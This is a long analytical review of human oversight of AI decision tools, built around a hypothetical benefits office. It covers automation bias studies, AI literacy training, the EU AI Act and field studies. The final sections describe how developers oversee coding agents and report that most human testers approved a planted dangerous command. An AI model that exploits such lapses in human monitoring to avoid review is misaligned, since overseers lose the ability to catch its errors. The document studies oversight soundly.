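Designers who want to weaken automation bias can ask overseers to judge a case before seeing the AI's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews user studies of AI assistance. It reports that people rely on AI more when they see a recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. Green, otherwise sceptical, also considers this approach promising.

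Committing to an answer before seeing the output does not remove the output's influence. All the laypeople in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment did this, and the average probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53 to 81 per cent. A first judgement can also make people stubborn. The pathologists seldom accepted an estimate on the other side of the threshold from their own, whether it was right or wrong. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the output first, so they don't show how much the order matters.

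If deciding a benefits file by hand takes 30 minutes, the caseworker can't do it in the nine minutes she has. The city could require a first judgement only for doubtful files, or ask for a provisional answer after a minute's reading. It would take a separate test to find out whether such a quick guess protects her from the tool's influence.

Explanations, which are supposed to show the overseer when the output is wrong, did not help people make better use of predictions in experiments that Green cites. They sometimes increased trust in wrong predictions, even when they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of working with it.

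Ziadeh and Knoche found more varied results and tried to explain them. In some studies, people who saw evidence against a recommendation spent more time considering it and trusted the system more, but in others such evidence only added to their mental workload. Information about the model as a whole, such as its training data and known biases, seemed most useful when people had to make predictions from tables of data, but it added little when they could check the output against a text themselves. In the benefits office, a link to the payslip behind an income figure might therefore help more than a paragraph about the figure. Reviewers of court cases were faster and more accurate with an assistant that supplied citations, which supports this idea.

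In the first Recchia experiment, half of the participants read a different kind of explanation, the model's arguments for each answer, before they talked to it. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their probabilities were less well calibrated, because they were also less sure of the model when it was right. The gain on wrong answers comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Across both groups, participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, which is most of the time a caseworker has for a file.

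The evidence on confidence displays is thinner. Recchia and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates as a remedy others have proposed for confirmation bias, but did not test them. The Joint Research Centre experiment offers an indirect hint. Its participants saw how strongly the tool preferred one applicant, and even a clear difference in grades barely influenced them, though a grade is not a probability that the tool is right. An accurate probability is quick to read and could direct the caseworker's attention to the doubtful files, but an overconfident one would draw her attention away from the files that need it most.

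An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second review. The pathologists felt more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. A city that let caseworkers escalate only the files they felt unsure about would therefore miss some of the errors they had accepted from the tool.

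### Reasons, planted errors and the stop control

Some authorities already require overseers to give written reasons. Allegheny County has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists this among the mechanisms researchers should evaluate. Such a rule can discourage overrides, because agreeing takes no writing. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove this imbalance, but caseworkers might soon start reusing the same explanation in every case.

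In the second Recchia experiment, the first wave of freelancers could earn a bonus by writing down their reasons, while the second wave had to write them. Accuracy without the list of questions was 74 per cent in both waves. But the researchers also began to pay for correct answers and changed the instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of requiring reasons. Spending two minutes writing reasons for each of 50 files would take the caseworker 100 minutes, more than a fifth of the day.

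Experimenters depend on cases with known answers to measure performance. An office could do the same by mixing planted errors, which are test cases with a known wrong recommendation, in with the real cases. The city would learn what share of errors its caseworkers catch, which it can't learn from override counts. The measurement is imprecise for a single caseworker. If she really catches 60 per cent, a test with 20 planted errors will usually put her between 40 and 80 per cent, and the 20 files will take three hours. Narrowing this range to ten points either way would take about 90 files, or nearly two working days. Testing each of the 20 caseworkers with 20 planted errors would give a figure for the whole office accurate to about five points.

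Planted errors might also make caseworkers more vigilant, if they know that the next file could be a test. But planting errors raises the share of wrong recommendations, and in the galaxy experiment the mix of cases changed how accurately people judged them. A caseworker who learned to recognise planted errors would look more careful than she is. The city would also have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a real applicant.

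A stop control differs from all of these because the person who presses it is judging the tool, not one file. Many of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed asked users only to accept or reject a finished recommendation, which corresponds to levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale of automation they use. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. A supervisor with a screen of daily totals works at one of these higher levels, so experiments on accepting or rejecting recommendations provide little evidence about her.

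The Parliament Magazine article mentions human operators who successfully intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger. A driver whose car is heading for an obstacle gets a clear and urgent signal. The benefits supervisor would have to notice that refusals had become slightly too frequent over several days. The article's other example is less encouraging for her, because people did not learn over several rounds that an algorithm was poor. Experimenters could test the control by letting a tool deteriorate halfway through a session and counting how many wrong decisions went out before someone stopped it. They should also count how often people stopped a tool that was working properly.

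### Experts on realistic tasks

Many of these experiments used people with no stake in the result, which may exaggerate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to make judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks that did not match their work. Three tested such experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that did not find the bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

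The subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the exact count is uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who earns a small fee per task gains by finishing quickly, and accepting the recommendation is the quickest way to finish. A clinician who decides about her own patients has reasons to check the recommendation. The experts in the pathology study also fit the pattern, as they accepted harmful advice in only about 7 per cent of their assessments, and those with more experience relied less on the AI.

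Task difficulty may also explain these results. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than establishing a present fact. Nobody assigned expertise or realism at random across these studies, so their effects are hard to separate from that of task difficulty. The evidence base is also small, since only 12 of the 41 papers in their overview tested the experts the system was built for.

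Weaker automation bias does not guarantee better oversight either. The human resources and banking professionals were experienced and sceptical of the tools, but neither prevented discrimination nor earned more than colleagues without AI. The review's finding is the more encouraging of the two for the benefits office, because caseworkers know the law and decide real claims. But an expert with a daily target, like the online workers, gains by finishing quickly.

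### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

The pathologists assessed 20 images in each round, and even the freelancers, who spent several weeks on the task, checked only 48 answers. A caseworker with nine minutes per file handles 20 files in three hours and about 1,000 in a month.

Errors are also much more common in the laboratory. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, one answer in four was wrong, and the researchers told participants to expect some errors. The benefits tool is wrong one time in 20, so a caseworker may go a whole morning without seeing an error. A session of an hour or two can't show how much her trust in the tool grows, or whether she loses the skill of working out an income herself because the tool always does it for her.

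Rosbach and colleagues note that their countdown may not resemble time pressure in clinical practice, which usually comes from a heavy caseload. A pathologist with ten seconds has to hurry, but a caseworker with a backlog can choose which checks to skip, and may skip the same ones every day. Colleagues and managers influence that choice. If the caseworker sees that everyone else accepts the tool's income figure and nobody complains, she will probably stop opening the payslips to check it.

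Months of work could also make her a better overseer than any newcomer in an experiment. She may discover that the tool mishandles seasonal jobs, hear from a colleague about a lost appeal, and learn which applicants to phone. To learn this way, she needs to find out which of her decisions were wrong, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews said they lacked this feedback.

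## Training studies and surveys of AI literacy

The experiments on overseers mostly tested people without special training, so they don't show whether training would help. Article 4 is based on the assumption that it would. "AI literacy" covers several things, and a course that teaches one of them may not improve the others much.

### Three kinds of literacy

| Kind of literacy | Example in the benefits office | How to measure it |
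|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of AI | The caseworker knows that a model learns patterns from data and can be wrong while sounding certain | A questionnaire or a multiple-choice test |
| Knowledge of one system's limits | She knows that the benefits tool often misjudges irregular incomes | Questions about the tool, or a task in which she predicts which files it will get wrong |
| Skill at detecting errors | She notices that the refusal on her screen contradicts the payslips | Files with known answers, some of them with wrong recommendations |

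In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of instruments for measuring such competences, Verí (2026) points out that people can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, or check its output carefully without much technical knowledge. For example, a caseworker who can explain machine learning might still accept a refusal based on a two-year-old income record, while a colleague who has never heard of training data may know that the tool gets seasonal work wrong.

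General knowledge of AI is the easiest to measure, because one test suits everybody. On AICOS-S, a 12-question test, the median score among German-speaking adults is eight. Testing knowledge of one system's limits requires questions about that system, which the provider or the city has to write. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that literacy work could include reports on how a model is likely to behave, since 85 per cent accuracy on a technical benchmark means little to an everyday user.

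Measuring detection requires two figures, over-reliance and under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person first disagrees with the AI and can then change her answer. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations she switches to, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations she doesn't switch to.

A single accuracy figure can hide a problem with how often people adopt right advice or resist wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with a language model. When the model's advice carried a supporting citation, they adopted right advice in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent without one. But they resisted wrong advice in only 35 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent without a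 citation. A link to the payslip would therefore help caseworkers who open it, but its mere presence may reassure those who don't.

### Self-ratings and test scores

Many organisations would find it simplest to ask staff to rate their own AI literacy, as researchers have often done. According to Verí, a review completed in mid-2024 found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

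Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared self-ratings with test results for 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. For the self-rating, teachers said how far they agreed that they were skilled in using AI for daily tasks. In the test, they chose, for example, which classroom task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Some teachers overestimated their AI literacy and others underestimated it. The 12 correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

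Verí pooled three other comparisons and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. A correlation of that size would mean that self-ratings account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores. The estimate is fragile because all three comparisons came from one research programme, and the correlation and p-value reported for the largest, which has 77 per cent of the weight, are inconsistent.

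Markus and colleagues developed the longer version of AICOS in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), and its scores correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings. Random error in the tests therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between self-ratings and test scores. More likely, self-ratings measure confidence and familiarity. People also need some knowledge of a subject to see what they don't know about it. The two methods often ask about different things, too. For example, a teacher may use AI skilfully every day without having heard of the temperature setting.

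AI literacy may not make people better judges of their own work. Fernandes and colleagues studied ChatGPT users in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that users generally overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more. This correlation does not show that a course would make anyone overconfident. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students worked through cases before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but did not seem to know whether it had helped.

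Self-reports can be informative when they ask about specific habits. Verí describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues that covers how people verify AI output, how motivated they are to understand it and how they reflect on its use. People with higher scores also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. A city could therefore learn much more by asking caseworkers how often they open the payslips than by asking them after a course whether they now feel confident about spotting errors.

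### What short courses change

Training studies can look successful because they measure something other than whether people can detect wrong answers. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to a short animation, a set of images or a control group. Both the animation and the images increased knowledge of ChatGPT, reduced trust in it, and made people less willing to ask it risky health questions without putting them off harmless ones. The trial measured what people intended to ask, and did not test whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

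*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) measured final decisions. The study randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who had read the text also rejected more of the correct advice.

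This combination would be harmful in the benefits office. Suppose every caseworker completed a course that left their hit rate at 60 per cent but raised their false-alarm rate from 10 to 15 per cent. With 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 a day, they would still miss 20 errors, but they would overturn about 143 correct recommendations instead of 95. Wrong decisions would rise from 115 to about 163 a day.

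Urging people to be suspicious seems to have a similar weakness. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, participants classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers deliberately reduced the quality of the advice during the experiments. According to TRR 318, the research centre where both work, telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. A general warning would probably lower a caseworker's criterion without raising her sensitivity.

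A course with practice in judging answers produced better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. In small groups, they then predicted whether a chatbot would answer a question satisfactorily, tried the question, judged the answer and revised the question if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, and the researchers compared them with pupils who had not attended.

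For each problem, pupils received a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7 per cent in the comparison group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

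Clerc and colleagues also measured how well pupils could tell complete questions from incomplete ones, using d′, the sensitivity index from signal detection theory. Sensitivity was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on a doubt. That would still be valuable in an office where caseworkers notice an odd figure but don't act on it.

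The study is limited because the school's timetable determined which classes attended, 27 pupils who had attended were absent for the test, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond two days. It also doesn't settle whether practice works better than general instruction. The pupils practised on other subjects, not on known failures of the chatbot in science, and the trial by Puppart and Aru differed from this one in age group, task and outcome. None of these trials randomly assigned some people to a general course and others to practice on a system's own errors, which is the comparison a city would need to choose a course.

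### Trained physicians and wrong advice

A longer course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial in Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

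Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

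The trial shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice often enough to do damage. It does not show whether training helps, because no untrained physicians took part. Untrained physicians might have lost either 28 or 40 points on the same cases.

An earlier trial by an overlapping team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap. All the physicians were trained, and those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, while those without it scored 42.6. The difference therefore comes from access to the model, though the paper concludes that AI education is critically needed. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

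*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that a change to the screen helped physicians who already had training. Three of the six recommendations they saw contained deliberate errors. Half of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light. The traffic light seems more promising because it showed physicians which cases to check, but it would fail if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

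Knowledge of the subject offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. For caseworkers, a refresher on how benefit law treats irregular income may be as useful as a lesson on AI.

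### What organisations do under Article 4

The European Commission has collected examples of literacy measures through two surveys. *Helping citizens understand AI*, a page on data.europa.eu, describes the resulting repository of more than 40 initiatives from companies and public bodies. It also mentions a summary report and a set of questions and answers from the AI Office. The page describes Article 4 in its old wording.

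A repository of this kind gives employers ideas, but it can't show what share of them train their staff, because it collects examples rather than sampling employers. Inclusion also doesn't prove that a measure works. Proving that would require testing staff before and after the course, preferably with a comparison group.

Training providers have adapted quickly to the new wording. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), published the day after the change took effect, welcomes it as pragmatic and stresses that employers must still take measures. AI Campus offers free courses to help with compliance, including an introduction to AI and a course on the essentials of the AI Act. Such courses can teach general knowledge to thousands of people at little cost, but they can't teach the caseworkers that their own tool misjudges self-employed applicants.

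The amended article requires official examples and recommendations but sets no deadline for them. These may also favour general knowledge over specific oversight tasks. The European Artificial Intelligence Board must take European competence frameworks into account, and the recital names one for citizens and one for primary and secondary schools. Both are reasonable starting points for general knowledge but have little to do with spending nine minutes checking each refusal.

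### The dispute over the weaker duty

The case for the 2026 change rests on the breadth of Article 4, which covers both a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis and a six-person firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters. The European Union also says in the recitals that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of obligations and possible sanctions. It gives no figure for the burden on smaller companies, but that part of its case is plausible because a useful test of detection needs cases with known answers, and preparing 40 of them takes about as long for two employees as for 200.

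The difficulty of measuring AI literacy strengthens the legislator's case, although the recital does not mention it. Verí found no basis for a pass mark that would show whether an employee is competent to use AI at work. An employer who had to prove a sufficient level would probably have used attendance lists or self-ratings, which are poor measures of performance.

The objection to the change is that nobody can check compliance with a duty that sets no level of AI literacy. An inspector can still check that staff took a suitable course, but given Puppart and Aru's trial, that is weak evidence that anyone will catch an error. The sentence that rules out any guaranteed level also removes a reason for employers to find out whether their staff will catch errors.

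The objection is sound, though the old wording was a weak check because it never defined a "sufficient" level. A duty to measure would meet both concerns better than either version. Organisations whose AI systems help decide people's benefits, jobs or health would have to test how often their overseers catch errors and how often those overseers overturn correct outputs, and keep the results for the inspector. The firm with the chatbot would have no such duty. The provider could prepare one set of test cases for all its customers, which would spare small deployers the fixed cost.

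If the Commission's guidelines interpret "necessary competence" in Article 26 as tested performance, that article could eventually require testing for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Until it applies, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's only training duty for the caseworkers.

### A course for the caseworkers

For the benefits tool, the evidence supports training with a short general part and a long practical one. A half-hour introduction could explain what the tool does, what its score means, and why a recommendation can be wrong even when its explanation sounds convincing. Another half-hour would cover where the tool tends to make mistakes, such as with self-employed applicants, and the rules on irregular income that caseworkers need to check those files.

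The remaining three hours would go to 20 old files, at nine minutes each, including ten that the tool got wrong. For each file, the caseworker decides, names the document that settles the matter, and immediately learns the right answer. She also practises what to do when in doubt, such as phoning the applicant or passing the file to the review desk. Several files should involve self-employed applicants whom the tool assessed correctly, because otherwise she may learn to override every refusal of a self-employed person. The city would have to repeat part of the course whenever the provider changes the tool, because its pattern of errors may change too.

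To find out whether practice is worth the effort, the city could randomly assign ten caseworkers to this course and ten to a general course of the same length. All 20 would judge a set of 40 new files before the course, straight afterwards and three months later. Half the files would contain a wrong recommendation. Some of these errors would be of a kind the course did not cover, because practice on familiar errors might make people overlook others. The city would count hits and false alarms separately. It would also ask a few questions about AI in general and the tool's limits, to check whether a group had learned facts without getting better at detecting errors.

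The test takes a lot of staff time. Each round takes a caseworker six hours, so three rounds would take 48 working days across the office. The test and practice files also need 70 recommendations known to be wrong, about as many as six weeks of blind sampling would yield at 250 files a week.

It is also imprecise. If caseworkers' true hit rates typically differ by about ten points, the result right after the course would be accurate to roughly 13 points either way. An improvement from 60 to 75 per cent would probably just be detectable, but an improvement of five points would not. Adjusting for scores from before the course would narrow the margin somewhat. Ten cities of the same size that used the same tool could narrow it to about four points by pooling their results.

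A set of files in which half the recommendations are wrong also differs from a normal day's files, in which one in 20 is wrong. The city should therefore follow both groups in their ordinary work. Suppose practice raised the hit rate to 75 per cent and cut the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, while the other group stayed at 60 and 10. Wrong decisions would fall from 115 to 60 per 1,000 files. That is a large gain, but still ten more wrong decisions than if caseworkers accepted every recommendation, so even well-trained caseworkers should send recommendations they doubt to a second reviewer. The city could measure the difference between the groups by also comparing the answers in the daily blind sample with the caseworkers' final decisions. In four weeks the sample would cover about 500 files from each group, with around 30 wrong decisions in the practice group and 58 in the other.

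## Field studies of oversight work

Field studies follow people who oversee an AI system as part of their regular job, so the studies can record which checks overseers drop after six months and whether anyone responds to their corrections. Field studies usually have fewer participants than laboratory experiments and seldom have reference answers, so they are better at describing the work than at measuring how many errors overseers catch.

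### What makes oversight a good job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* draws on work design, a field of psychology that studies how tasks and responsibilities affect people's motivation. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of error the system tended to make, or to focus on borderline grades.

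The study matched what participants wanted to SMART, an existing model that names five characteristics of good work.

| Characteristic | What it means for an overseer | How the benefits office could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The task calls for a variety of skills and has a purpose she can see | She reads 50 similar files a day |
| Mastery | She understands the system and her role, and gets feedback on her performance | Nobody tells her how appeals end |
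| Autonomous | She can choose how and when to do the work | The software fixes the order of files and checks |
| Relational | She has contact with colleagues and with the people affected | She never speaks to an applicant |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable, and her tasks do not conflict with the AI's | A file with 12 payslips gets the same nine minutes as any other |

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

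*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed all five characteristics through a three-month university term. The overseers were eight tutors on a statistics course with 159 students, who discussed exercises each week with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching tutorials and marking exercises, each tutor read anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on at least five a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors were on the loop rather than in it, because students had already seen the assistant's answers by the time the tutors reviewed them.

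One researcher observed 12 weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two one-hour workshops, after six and twelve weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and worked in groups of four to sort them. After the first workshop, the researchers designed six changes, which the tutors used from week nine. The researchers describe all six as interface modifications, although the last one altered the assistant itself.

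| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors pick conversations to review, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control, and the task became more stimulating |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment for the others | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback Inbox | Showed tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Tutors welcomed it, but one wanted it more often and in real time |
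| Save-For-Later | Let tutors mark a conversation and return to it | Tutors discussed it little; one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake or misconception | It made interventions more direct, but students could not reply |
| AI Behaviour Change | Revised the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' earlier feedback | Tutors valued seeing an effect, but it happened only once |

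Tutors were bothered mainly by the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. Seven tutors raised this last concern in the first workshop, and all eight raised it in the second, after the changes. Tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the task, though one had said earlier that the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons".

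In the questionnaires, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors after the changes and stayed level for the eighth. Ratings of contact with other people stayed level or fell for seven of the eight, even though tutors praised Peer Sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise offered. That is possible, but the data can't confirm it, because all the tutors received all six changes at once and no group kept the old interface. The tutors also used the changes for only about three weeks, towards the end of a term, when their own courses were probably becoming more demanding.

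The study also did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. It is good evidence about how the job felt to these eight people. A better job plausibly leads to better oversight, but the study does not show that it does.

### Why a better screen was not enough

The tutors had good reason to doubt their impact, because the team changed the assistant in response to their feedback only once, in week nine, when it made the explanations shorter and the hints less revealing. Their lecturer sensibly wanted to judge the quality of the feedback before it changed an assistant that students were using.

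Faas and colleagues conclude that this is an oversight problem rather than an interface problem. An interface can show a tutor that her comment led to a change only if someone has read the comment, decided what to do about it and altered the assistant.

The tutors also lacked a standard to judge by. One realised they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. Such contradictions are hard to avoid when nobody has decided how much help the assistant should give. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to settle the question. A caseworker may likewise need a ruling on, say, how many months of seasonal income to average.

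Tutors found workarounds when the official tools didn't meet their needs. Before Peer Sharing existed, they shared anonymised conversations in private channels, and one tutor later used Student Messaging for feedback meant for the AI. A city should expect similar workarounds from its caseworkers. If they discuss the tool's mistakes only in a private chat group, they will learn from each other, but the provider will never hear about the mistakes.

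Several tutors valued the task because it taught them how the assistant answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because an overseer who learns from the system what a good answer looks like becomes less able to judge its answers independently.

### Loss of skill

A longer study of specialists found signs of this dependence. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists at a North American hospital system through its first 12 months with a tool they call RadPlan, which proposes radiation treatment plans that staff can adjust. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists (who draw up the treatment plans) and eight administrators. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

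By the hospital's own measures, RadPlan was a success, making planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing what the tool produced. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. Staff remained more careful with rare and complex cases, where some ignored the tool altogether.

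The evidence is mostly self-reported. In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without RadPlan and took longer than they once did, but the paper gives no times from before or after. No hospital without the tool took part. The paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although its list of participants has only 12. The study does establish that experienced staff noticed a change in themselves while every official figure was improving.

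*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies performed without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI assistance to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

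For the benefits office, such a loss would matter most when the tool stops and caseworkers have to decide by hand. Some of the radiation staff practised on their own initiative. One made a plan a week without RadPlan, and another organised a weekly bet where colleagues predicted its output to win a free coffee. Similarly, a caseworker could work out one income each day before looking at the tool's figure.

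The researchers also added a display that logged who had changed a plan, when and why. Only clinicians, not their managers, could see this log. Participants said that seeing colleagues override RadPlan made them less inclined to accept its plans blindly, although nobody tested whether their overrides became more accurate. Staff also used the log to argue successfully against a staff cut, and a dosimetrist in a later workshop described each documented rejection as evidence that the job was still necessary. If a city collects override reasons, the staff who write them may be partly trying to protect their jobs.

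### Overrides at a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers better evidence on whether professionals catch a tool's errors. Screeners at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect warrant investigation. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a technical fault that made the tool display some wrong scores, comparing the scores screeners saw with those the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they knew what the caller had said and could look up a family's history, so they did not have to rely on the score to understand the case. A caseworker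 who reads only the tool's summary does have to rely on the tool.

The fault gave this study a comparison that most field studies lack. The result shows that screeners resisted miscalculated scores, but it does not show that they made the right decision about each child, because even a corrected score is only a prediction.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the hotline. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation would have been 20 per cent. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9 per cent. This contrasts with the laboratory finding that professionals adopted some of a tool's bias, although a smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate. Through interviews and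 observations, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) also found that screeners considered context the tool did not have, and that pressure from their organisation affected how far they relied on it.

### Developers who supervise software agents

Software agents, which plan a programming task and carry it out with tools, give their overseers much more to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do.

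The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They agreed on a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They could watch it work but rarely did, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. Above all, they reviewed the result. How strictly they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

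Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and there was so much of it. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. So some treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as choosing efficient over perfect oversight. A caseworker in the benefits office faces a similar temptation, because she can check that a recommendation has a sensible explanation much faster than she can check the income.

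Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's own agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

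Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that reading but do not prove it. People who still use the product after 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's own model assigned these categories.

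Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

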